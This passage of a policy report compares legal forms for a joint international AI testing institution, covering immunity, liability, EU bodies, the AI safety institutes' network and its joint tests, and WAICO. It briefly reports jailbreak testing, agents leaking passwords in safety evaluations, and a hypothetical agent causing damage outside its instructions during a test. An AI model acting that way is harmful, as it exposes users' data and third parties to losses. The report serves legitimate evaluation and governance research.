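If an organisation with SKAO's immunity had run the same test, the companies would probably have lost before a judge considered any of this. SKAO's protocol makes an exception for road accidents but not for software. The companies might argue that an unauthorised attack was not an official activity, but the test itself was, and the alleged negligence was in how the staff set it up. The staff would also be immune, even after leaving their jobs.

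The companies could next sue the member states. The Tin Council judgment concerned contracts, so it does not settle whether a government would be liable for its own negligence, for example if its ministry had supplied insecure computers for the test. The companies could also sue the model's developer, which has no immunity. The developer would reply that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, but it might still face years of litigation. Developers who foresaw this would want the institution to agree to cover their losses before they gave it access. The institution's immunity could therefore make it harder for it to get access to models.

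### Paying for the damage

The simplest remedy is for the organisation to waive its immunity and let a claim go ahead. SKAO's council can do this in individual cases. The protocol also requires a waiver when immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's interests, but this duty applies to people, such as the director-general and staff, and may not cover the organisation itself. An injured company would depend on governments voting to allow a lawsuit that might cost them money. An AI treaty should settle the matter in advance by including an exception for damage caused by a model under test, similar to the one for vehicles.

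Immunity from lawsuits and the inviolability of archives are separate rules, so founders can allow claims for damage against an institution and still let it protect secrets, such as a company's model, by refusing to hand them over.

Insurance makes it more likely that a successful claimant gets paid, but a liability policy is of limited use if immunity prevents claimants from establishing liability. The host agreement could require the institution to buy cover and forbid the insurer to rely on the institution's immunity. Insurers have little experience of AI agents acting outside their instructions, so they might exclude the worst cases or charge too much. If so, the members would need a reserve fund and an agreement on how much each member pays to replenish it.

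Arbitration is a private hearing before judges whom the parties choose. It works well for suppliers and developers, who can put an arbitration clause in their contracts. Under SKAO's convention, unresolved disputes among members, or between members and the organisation, go to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, and SKAO's immunity does not block the resulting awards. This exception to immunity does not mention awards to suppliers, so an AI treaty should extend the exception to them.

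Arbitration clauses do not help injured people who have no contract with the institution. For them, the institution could create a claims procedure with an independent panel, a deadline for decisions and a duty to pay what the panel awards. The panel would need access to the records of the test, because the institution's archives are inviolable and the injured party could hardly prove negligence without the best evidence, which is held there. Cleared experts could examine the records in confidence and report only what the claim required.

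### Starting before ratification

Even a well-drafted treaty may take effect too late for AI. At the growth rate that Bengio and colleagues report, the cost of training a leading model would rise about tenfold in the 22 months that SKAO's treaty took to enter into force. CERN's treaty took fifteen months, but one for an AI testing body might take longer. Kowarski explains that CERN's founders favoured high-energy physics partly because it was close to atomic energy without touching the secrets of uranium fission. An AI testing body would handle secrets from the start, so parliaments might examine its treaty more slowly.

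In *The European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) as the New Normal*, Rüffin, Cramer and Tiemann examined documents from 42 European research facilities. They found that a major reason for choosing the ERIC, an EU legal form, instead of a treaty was to gain benefits such as tax exemptions without long negotiations. Yet the ERIC process seems to take at least two or three years, which is no faster than CERN took to go from the first meeting of delegates to a treaty in force.

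A provisional council lets founders start work before the treaty takes effect. CERN's temporary agreement required little money, and states that had signed but not yet ratified could take part in all the council's work. When the permanent convention was ready for signature, the members extended the temporary agreement and kept contributing. Builders began major excavation near Geneva in May 1954, four months before the convention took effect, and scientists left secure jobs relying on a "moral commitment". Kowarski acknowledges that all this would have been wasted if ratification had failed. He helped to run the provisional organisation and writes as an enthusiast, but the small amount it spent supports his favourable view. The total was about 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3% of the planners' seven-year estimate for the laboratory.

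States can also start early through provisional application, which means agreeing to follow a treaty before completing the formalities of joining. Spain provisionally applied SKAO's convention from June 2023, fourteen months before it entered into force for Spain. This can help a state joining an existing organisation, but some countries' constitutions restrict it, and a state may be unable to grant immunities until its parliament has changed the law.

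An interim AI council could start by hiring researchers, funding outside projects, designing tests and studying open-weight models. It should not hold a company's unreleased model until the host state has given the council legal protection. It should also not run tests that might affect outsiders until someone has accepted liability for those tests. CERN's temporary council had legal personality in its members' territory, but its agreement did not grant it immunity.

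The founders also need to plan the handover from the interim body to the permanent one. When CERN's permanent convention took effect, the temporary agreement ended automatically, but the new council had not yet met. For eight days the secretary-general, Edoardo Amaldi, was solely responsible for the property of an organisation with 120 staff. An AI treaty should specify who takes over the interim body's contracts and computers, and whether its agreements with developers continue.

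## Can a company or an EU body do the job?

Governments can also share a laboratory without founding a treaty organisation. Two of Europe's X-ray laboratories are companies under national law, and the EU has two legal forms of its own for joint research. These forms can be quicker or cheaper to set up, but each either lacks a protection that an AI safety institution might need or restricts a group of members it might need.

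### Laboratories owned by governments

To set up a convention company, governments sign a treaty, called a convention, in which they agree to build and fund a laboratory. Under the convention, they entrust the laboratory to a company under the host state's law, and each government names a shareholder, often a national research body. International law binds the governments to one another, while the company hires staff and signs contracts like any other firm in the country.

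The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, which produces intense X-rays for studying materials and living tissue, works this way. According to Witte's *Legal and governance issues*, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom began with a two-year memorandum of understanding with a fixed budget. They then had to start building or abandon the project. Governments signed a three-page protocol on 22 December 1987, and construction began in January 1988. Twelve governments signed the full convention on 16 December 1988.

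The deadline may explain this speed as much as the legal form does. CERN's builders also started before its treaty took effect, but they had a signed text. ESRF's founders took a bigger risk by starting with only a three-page agreement. If the talks on the convention had failed, they would have been left with an unfinished machine.

The convention gave the facility to a *société civile*, a French partnership with legal personality. According to Witte, the founders wanted to avoid the high cost of an intergovernmental institute, and French law gave them wide freedom to write the company's rules. The neutron laboratory next door was already a société civile, so the two could treat their staff alike. Each shareholder had to hold at least 4% of the company, and votes were proportional to shares. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden therefore formed a joint shareholder, as did Belgium and the Netherlands.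 Small countries could join an AI institution in the same way.

The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg used to record chemical reactions as they happen, is a *GmbH*, a German limited liability company. Its founders also wanted to avoid the cost of an intergovernmental institute, but they asked for limited liability. A société civile does not provide this, since its members are liable for its debts in proportion to their shares. Witte explains that a German civil partnership had the same weakness, a public limited company had more cumbersome rules, and a foundation would have been too independent of its founders.

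The XFEL was slow to set up even though it was organized as a company. Negotiators considered the legal texts "quasi final" in June 2006, but governments signed the convention only on 30 November 2009. The XFEL's memorandum, unlike ESRF's, had no time limit or fixed budget. Fourteen countries joined the memorandum one after another, while Germany advanced most of the money. Two of them, China and the United Kingdom, had not signed the convention by 2012.

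The German accelerator laboratory DESY founded the company alone on 28 September 2009, two months before the signing. Shareholders from Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, Denmark and Slovakia joined on the day of the signing, and Hungary and Poland followed in 2010. DESY then held 65% of the shares and the Russian shareholder 26%. An AI institution could copy this sequence. One country's research body could found the company, appoint a director and rent an office, and bodies from other countries could buy shares when their governments were ready. The founder would have to accept that some might never join.

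### What national law costs

A treaty can exempt an organisation from tax, but a company is subject to the host country's tax rules. In 2017, eight years after the XFEL company was founded, it was still unclear how German value added tax (VAT) rules applied to DESY's services for it. Lending staff between the company and DESY also caused legal difficulties. The sums could be much larger for an AI laboratory. At Germany's standard rate of 19%, VAT that the company could not reclaim would add €190 million to a €1 billion order of chips. The other members would help pay this tax, which would go to the host's treasury.

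The X-ray laboratories lost little in practice by forgoing immunity, because most of their work is not secret. An AI testing company would lose much more, because a German judge could order it to produce a developer's unreleased model as evidence, and police with a warrant could search its offices. On the other hand, a person harmed by one of its tests could sue it in an ordinary court.

The convention is a treaty, so governments could write stronger protections into it. But the host would then probably have to change its national law for one company, and the founders would lose much of the time they had hoped to save.

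A company's neutrality depends on who owns it as well as on whose law governs it. France's research bodies held 27.5% of ESRF in 2012, so the other members could outvote them. But DESY, a German research centre, owns most of the XFEL company and runs its accelerator. An American or Chinese developer could reasonably regard a testing company set up like XFEL as part of the German state.

### The European Research Infrastructure Consortium

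In 2009 the EU created the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a ready-made legal form for research facilities that several states share. The founders send their statutes and a scientific plan to the European Commission, which creates the body by issuing a decision, so governments don't need their national parliaments to ratify a treaty (Moskovko, Astvaldsson and Hallonsten, *Who Is ERIC?*, 2019). The body has legal personality in every EU country.

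According to the European Commission's *ERIC Practical guidelines* (2015), a first check takes about three months and the formal decision another six. Governments also must agree on the statutes before applying, which probably accounts for the rest of the two or three years that Rüffin and colleagues found.

Only states and intergovernmental organisations can be members of a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC). An ERIC needs at least one EU country and two others that are either in the EU or associated with its research programmes. Any other state may join if the statutes allow it, but EU and associated countries must together hold most of the votes. The United States could therefore pay for most of an AI safety ERIC and still be outvoted whenever those countries agreed.

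An ERIC counts as an international organisation for only two purposes. It can be exempt from VAT and excise duties, and it can write its own purchasing rules instead of following EU procurement law. For most other matters, including employment, it follows the law of the country where it has its seat. Members' liability is normally limited to their contributions, in which case the ERIC must buy insurance. These rules are better for an injured outsider than SKAO's immunity, but an unreleased model that a company shared with the ERIC would have no special protection from the host country's courts.

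Two further rules could cause trouble for an AI institution. First, an ERIC must operate on a non-economic basis, apart from limited activities closely related to its main task. Offering free tests would comply, but regularly charging developers for evaluations might not. Ryan (2023) notes in *Research infrastructures with European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) status* that the Commission still listed the line between economic and non-economic work as a pending question in 2014. Second, an ERIC must give European researchers effective access to its facility. A testing body could perhaps comply by sharing its computers and its work on open-weight models, while keeping companies' secret models on a separate system.

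The form has proved popular. Ryan counted 25 ERICs in January 2023 and reports that they and some other European facilities had attracted about €20 billion of investment. Moskovko and colleagues point out that the European Spallation Source, a neutron facility in Sweden, costs a thousand times more to establish than a clinical trials network with the same legal form. They also report that banks and officials did not always recognise the form, so some ERICs struggled to open accounts, apply for loans or reclaim VAT. When an ERIC's work was spread across several countries, only its coordinating office could be exempt from VAT.

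Countries outside the EU also use the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC). The European Commission lists Israel and the United Kingdom among the founders of an ERIC for Holocaust research. It also lists a treaty organisation, the European Southern Observatory, as a founder of the Cherenkov Telescope Array Observatory, which had earlier used a German non-profit company as its interim legal body. An AI institution could likewise start as a company and become an ERIC later, provided its contracts with developers allowed the transfer.

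### Joint Undertakings

A joint undertaking is more closely tied to the EU. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to set up joint undertakings, or any other structure it needs, to carry out its research programmes. National ministers in the Council adopt the founding regulation by qualified majority, so no single government can block it. They must consult the European Parliament but do not need its consent.

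The EU is itself a member of a joint undertaking, and companies can join as private members, usually through industry associations. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers with the participating states, had two private members when the Council renewed its legal basis in 2021, according to European Sources Online's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*. Countries outside the EU usually take part by associating with EU research programmes, as the United Kingdom did. This is a roundabout route for a government that wants to share only AI safety work.

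Joint Undertakings have legal protections that a company or an ERIC lacks. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the founding law of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, covers privileges and immunities, liability, and the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice. The EU's protocol on privileges makes the premises and archives of such bodies inviolable. People can still claim compensation in the Court of Justice for damage the bodies cause. An AI testing body with this status could normally refuse to give a developer's model to a national court, but it would be liable for an accident it caused. The protection would apply only inside the EU.

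EuroHPC's employees come under the EU's staff rules, which set pay by grade, so a manager cannot simply match an AI company's offer. EuroHPC is also temporary: its founding law sets a final deadline of 31 December 2033, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/1173*. A laboratory with similar terms would need new legislation to continue its long-term research.

### The Good Lobby's comparison

The Good Lobby's legal study for the Centre for Future Generations compared six models:

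- CERN
- Euratom, the European nuclear energy community
- the European Research Council, which funds scientists
- EuroHPC
- the ERIC
- Imec, a chip research centre that is a non-profit body under Belgian law

The Good Lobby judged possible legal forms against the needs of a "CERN for AI" that would build and sell models as well as study them. It favoured a Joint Undertaking because it can combine public and private money, do commercial work and, if its board agrees, distribute profits to members. The founders can also decide whether companies and foreign partners sit on the board. Petropoulos and colleagues, who commissioned the study, add that a Joint Undertaking can offer competitive salaries and start quickly. They say the European Research Council cannot act as a legal entity or do research with private partners.

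The study does not explain what was wrong with the ERIC or Imec. An ERIC cannot have private members and can do only limited commercial work, which would rule it out for the study's purposes. Imec is harder to rule out, since a national non-profit can open quickly and has more freedom over pay than most public bodies. The study also left out the convention company, which can take money from states and companies, sell products and admit any country on equal terms. ESRF and the XFEL had used this form for years, so the study should have included it in the comparison.

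The commercial advantages don't apply to an institution that only tests and studies AI, so the case for a Joint Undertaking depends much more on its speed and its freedom to hire. EuroHPC's record supports the case on speed but not on hiring.

### EuroHPC's speed and its staff

Petropoulos and colleagues say that EuroHPC was operational ten months after the Commission proposed it in January 2018. Agence Europe reported that its first regulation was in force by October 2018. But the Commission ran EuroHPC until it became autonomous in September 2020. By late May 2021 it had opened its first supercomputer, which cost €17.2 million. Ten months is therefore a fair estimate of the time needed to obtain a legal basis, but not to open a laboratory. Renewing that legal basis also took almost ten months, from September 2020 to July 2021.

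EuroHPC had more trouble with hiring. The European Court of Auditors found that it could recruit only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, which was short of its target. EuroHPC blamed a lack of administrators and difficulty finding rare specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues call it a cautionary tale and say that earlier Joint Undertakings voluntarily accepted restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements, which a new institution should not do.

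Exempting AI researchers from the EU staff rules may be difficult, because the Council wrote those rules into EuroHPC's founding regulation. Ministers would have to make the exception and defend it to other EU staff. It is also unclear how far higher pay would have helped, since EuroHPC did not mention salaries in its explanation to the auditors. A new body should probably hire its administrators first, so they can process applications from everyone else.

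EuroHPC can manage with a small staff because other organisations host and operate its supercomputers. An AI safety laboratory would have to employ many more specialists itself, so the same hiring rules would harm it more.

### EuroHPC's new role in AI

The EU has since given EuroHPC a much larger job. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since 20 January, lets it support the AI gigafactories that companies will build and run. The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. The participating states must at least match this, and the companies pay the rest, plus all the running costs. EuroHPC was already overseeing 19 smaller "AI factories", which give researchers and businesses computing time and support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

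The new law gives public bodies some control over mostly private gigafactories. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the project. The companies need this body's approval before they substantially change the gigafactory's ownership or strategic purpose, or give access to foreign organisations that might raise security concerns. A joint AI safety institution could use similar vetoes if it relied on a private data centre.

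Openness to other countries is more limited. Every gigafactory must be in an EU member state, and the EU can exclude foreign companies on security grounds. Companies from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with the EU are, in principle, exempt from these restrictions. These rules suit a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on others, but they would be awkward for a testing body that wanted the US and Chinese governments to trust its results.

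Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that three of the seven planned sites must have at least 100,000 advanced chips each and the other four at least 75,000. Only about €1 billion of EU money was firmly committed when EuroHPC opened the competition in July 2026, and further EU funding depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The law had passed quickly, but in November EuroHPC moved one of its two deadlines to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

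A safety institution would not need to be a Joint Undertaking to use the EU's share of gigafactory computing time, which will be free for public bodies in EU countries and in countries associated with the relevant EU programmes. A national institute or publicly owned laboratory might qualify, but it would have to compete with other users. It should not put a company's secret model on a shared machine without strong safeguards.

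### The forms compared

| | Treaty organisation | Convention company | ERIC | Joint Undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 15 months from signing to entry into force for CERN, 22 for SKAO | ESRF began building weeks after a short protocol; the XFEL needed over three years to turn "quasi final" texts into a signed convention | Nine months for the formal procedure, at least two or three years in practice | About ten months for EuroHPC's legal basis, but over two years to autonomy |
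| **Liability** | Usually separate from its members, and often immune from lawsuits | Members' liability is limited in a GmbH but not in a société civile; outsiders can sue the company | Normally limited to members' contributions, with compulsory insurance | The body is liable for damage it causes, and the EU's Court of Justice hears claims |
| **Hiring** | Own staff rules, often with tax-free salaries | Host country's employment law, with pay set by the company | Employment law of the country where it has its seat | EU staff rules at EuroHPC; the Council would have to agree to others |
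| **Private money** | Depends on the treaty; CERN's members are states | Possible through shares or contracts if the convention allows it | No private members, and only limited commercial income | Companies can join and contribute |
| **Non-European states** | Can join on equal terms if the treaty allows it | Can join on equal terms if the convention allows it | Can join, but EU and associated countries keep most of the votes | Usually through association with EU programmes |

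## How much can states do without a new legal body?

Nine countries and the European Union already test AI models together without a treaty organisation, a shared company or an EU body. They do so through the Network, which has no legal personality and is based on a statement of intent. Governments can go further by contract without founding an organisation, as they have in nuclear safety and energy research.

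### How the Network works

The Network began with a statement that governments signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the statement set no specific goals and listed only things that cooperation "may include".

National institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members planned to cooperate on research, develop common testing practices, agree on how to interpret results, and involve countries at all levels of development. All four plans include the words "as appropriate"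 or "where appropriate", so each member decides for itself how much to do.

The United States was the Network's first chair, as MeriTalk reported at the time. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the Network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same.

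Before the Network launched, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as a gathering of entities "rather than itself an entity", with no formal way to admit members or make decisions. The paper proposed a secretariat, tiers of membership with different voting rights, and joint funding. The members now have a coordinator, but their public statements don't mention voting rules or a common fund.

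### Three joint tests

The Network's tests have still been useful. In the autumn 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same school maths problems to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The scores they measured differed by more than five percentage points. The three teams then compared their code and found that the gap arose because their software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

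On a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model, and the model's scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect. Without this kind of comparison, differences in method alone could lead two governments to disagree about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

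The second exercise, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. For the language tests, the members translated over 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them in ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes or private information, and others were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades.

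*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The AI grader was less reliable than it first appeared. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*). Each language was tested in a single run, and most had only a few reviewers.

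The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user what to do.

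The agents often failed to behave safely. One model behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language and the other in about 35%. The highest rates in the earlier exercise were about 99%, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that the two exercises used different models and tasks. In a separate set of hacking tests led by the UK, faults in the practice computers affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the models may have been better at hacking than their scores suggest.

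All three exercises were mainly about how to test models. They also avoided the problem of secrecy. The first two used models that anyone could download. The third included closed models, but the published reports don't name them.

### Does the United States still take part?

Accounts of the United States' role are inconsistent, partly because the second exercise produced more than one report. Vij and colleagues' report on languages lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them. But *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' official summary of the whole exercise, credits the United States with helping to analyse the cybersecurity results.

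The United States does not appear in either official account of the third exercise, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports that the US attended the July 2025 meeting of Network directors where Singapore and the UK presented the findings.

The United States has remained active in other ways. Its national institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the Network's meeting in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) still counts the United States as a member and describes CAISI's aims in the Network, which include practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The document does not mention joint tests.

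Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for every joint exercise the Network had published by October 2026 and found only these three. The United States still belongs to the Network and helps write its guidance, but it last took part in a documented joint test in February 2025. The Network has published no exercise for the United States to join since July 2025.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has meanwhile concentrated on guidance. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers only automated evaluations of models, and the members plan to cover agents next.

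Some of the practical work is now bilateral. Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise by testing whether agents leak information during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up accounts for new employees (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information sharing, as well as possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Two institutes can agree on a test faster than a group of ten can, but the institutes left out have no say in it.

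### The limits of a memorandum

States can sign a memorandum of understanding quickly because it normally isn't binding, but its title alone doesn't determine whether it is. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had bound themselves by signing the minutes of a meeting. Governments that want to avoid legal duties therefore choose their verbs carefully. The Network's mission statement, for example, repeatedly uses "plan" and "intend".

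Because the Network has no legal personality, it cannot sign an access agreement with a developer, rent a data centre or employ anyone. It could not run the Paris Declaration's shared repository itself, although the declaration names the Network as one place for joint work.

The lack of a common budget affects who controls the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the graders.

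Canada is a rich country, and there is no record of it running models in any of the exercises either, so money does not fully explain this division of work. Both countries may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis. But a member that has never run a test can't easily check the leader's results or continue the testing if the leader stops.

Members also have no duty to share results or access. In 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies might refuse voluntary testing if they knew many governments would see the results, and that governments would hold back findings that affected national security. In early 2026, the members still listed what to share as an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

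The British institute's temporary loss of access to new models in September 2026 shows how little protection a memorandum gives. The American and British institutes had agreed in an April 2024 memorandum to work closely together, and both belonged to the Network. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House nonetheless wanted American agencies to review the models first "because they're American companies". *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the later reversal, which Britain had no legal right to demand, as a softening of the administration's stance.

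### A contract with the host

Participants can create binding duties without a new organisation by signing a contract with an existing one. The Halden research reactor in Norway ran this way for almost sixty years. Norway's Institute for Energy Technology owned the reactor, employed the staff and held the licence. In 1958 it signed an agreement with nuclear organisations from other European countries, under what is now the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The participants helped pay for a joint programme of experiments on fuel and materials, and the agency provided the international framework but did not run the reactor.

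The participants, who came to include regulators, electricity companies and fuel manufacturers from about twenty countries, renewed the programme for three years at a time. They supervised the joint programme through a common board and shared its results. A participant could also pay the Norwegian institute for a separate experiment and keep those results to itself. An AI testing project could likewise conduct joint research on methods for all participants and confidential tests under separate contracts.

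The weakness of the arrangement became clear in June 2018, when the institute's board decided to close the reactor for good, largely for financial reasons. A faulty valve had already stopped the reactor, and the participants were only six months into a three-year programme. They had paid for research but owned no share of the reactor, so they could not make Norway restart it.

In 2021, the Nuclear Energy Agency launched a replacement programme that spreads the experiments over reactors in several countries. Halden's research on how people operate complex plants did not need the reactor and continued as a separate project. Participants in an AI project could replace their host more easily, because another institute can copy test software and data. The contract should require the host to keep a current copy with a second participant, except for company models that the developer allows only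 the host to hold.

The British or Singaporean institute could host such a project now. Singapore and Kenya are not OECD members, but non-members have joined Nuclear Energy Agency projects and could join this one too. The host would have to obey its own country's law even if the contract promised secrecy.

### Paying for chosen tasks

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a looser arrangement for countries that share only some interests. It oversees about 40 technology programmes, on subjects from solar heating to nuclear fusion. Governments or the organisations they nominate sign an agreement and send representatives to an executive committee. Each programme divides its work into tasks, and participants join only the ones they want. They can pay into a common fund, contribute their own researchers and laboratories, or both. Each task has an operating agent, a participant or company that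 manages the task and signs any contracts.

The IEA's 2003 framework for these programmes allows a new programme to run for up to five years before it needs an extension. Companies can join as sponsors, but they can't have greater rights than governments. Countries outside the IEA can also join, and China takes part in many of the programmes. A similar programme for AI could therefore include China in a task on preventing accidents, for example, without giving it access to a task on hacking.

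This structure would also address Kenya's problem in the joint tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Kenya could lead a task on fraud in African languages, with its own platform and scoring rules, and other countries could help pay for it.

These programmes can build equipment as well as share research. Nine countries used one to build two small solar power plants in southern Spain around 1980, with the German aerospace research centre as operating agent. But somebody has to own the equipment and employ the staff. The programme on greenhouse gas technology uses a British company as its operating agent, so it still relies on a small legal body.

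When members can choose their tasks, several governments might pay for tests of biological weapons risks while nobody volunteers to maintain the shared software. An AI programme would need a compulsory fee for this common work, and members who disliked the fee could leave when the term ended.

### A pooled research fund

The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project needs even less structure, because it mostly pays for work that others do. Its funding had passed £27 million by February 2026. Its partners include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Australia's AI Safety Institute and two British public research funders.

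The institute runs a single competition, so the partners do not each need their own application forms and reviewers. The fund also needs little secrecy, since most of the researchers intend to publish. In exchange, the partners leave much of the control with the institute. A foreign government that disagreed with the institute's priorities could object or refuse to pay for the next round.

The fund's future depends on the British budget as well as on the partners. If a new British government lost interest, existing grants could run to completion, but another agency would have to take over running the competition. This risk is manageable for projects lasting a year or two but serious for a permanent team of forty researchers, who would need an employer with secure funding.

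### When contracts are no longer enough

All of these arrangements can start faster than a treaty organisation. The Network began its pilot within six months of the Seoul statement, and Halden could start quickly because Norway was already building the reactor. A technology programme would probably take longer to start, since the participants must agree on a text and the supervising body must approve it. But once the programme exists, the participants can add tasks without renegotiating the whole agreement.

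The Network is enough for comparing methods and testing public models, but not when members need to hold money together or rely on one another for results. A pooled fund lets them pay for outside research together, but it is not enough if they want an equal say or a permanent laboratory. A technology programme lets each government control what it pays for, but it works poorly when most of the cost is for staff and computers that every task needs.

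A contract with a host can support a permanent laboratory, and for AI testing it is probably the best of the four options. It gives participants enforceable promises and a say in the programme. It is no longer enough when they have paid for so much equipment that they need to own part of it, or when nobody else could take over the work if they lost the host.

Secrecy may force the change earlier. A contract can forbid participants from passing on a company's secrets, but it cannot give the host immunity from its own courts. A developer that trusts the British government might still lend an unreleased model to a project in London. But if a developer also demands protection from British courts and ministries, the participants will need a treaty or new legislation, even for a project with only a dozen staff.

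## Who may join, and how are votes counted?

A developer that lends an unreleased model to a joint institution will want to know which governments belong to it, and a government that funds the institution will want to know when the other members can outvote it. Founders can deal with this distrust by choosing members carefully or by giving each member enough votes to protect itself, and most institutions do some of both.

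Under open membership, any state that accepts the treaty can join. More governments then have a reason to believe the institution's findings, and countries that only use AI get a say in how others test it. But the founders may have to share a laboratory with a state they suspect of stealing from them. Selective membership avoids this problem, though the excluded states may distrust the results and set up their own institution. WAICO is open by design, while the Network still has the ten members it started with.

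### WAICO, an organisation open to every state

The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said that any willing government could join and that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, as reported in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

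Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). At a conference the next day, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Eight more countries signed that month: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November.

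None of WAICO's first 37 members belongs to the EU, and the United States, Britain and Japan are also absent. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Only Kenya is also in the Network, and none of the 37 is among the nine states on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Declaration.

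Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all
- to expand international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment
- to narrow the gap in access to AI between countries
- to address the risks of AI together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems

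Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and sets out its functions. WAICO will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members build their own capacity, and coordinate their strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It will also encourage scientific cooperation and open-source development, support the UN's work on AI governance, and cooperate with other international organisations.

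WAICO's two main organs are the Council, which makes decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, taking geographical balance into account. It can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. With that status, the United States could send observers without joining or paying.

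Any state may apply for membership, and the agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve the application. At least two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to take a decision. They first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, so a single hostile member can't keep an applicant out. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision. All members' votes count equally, including those of Dominica and China.

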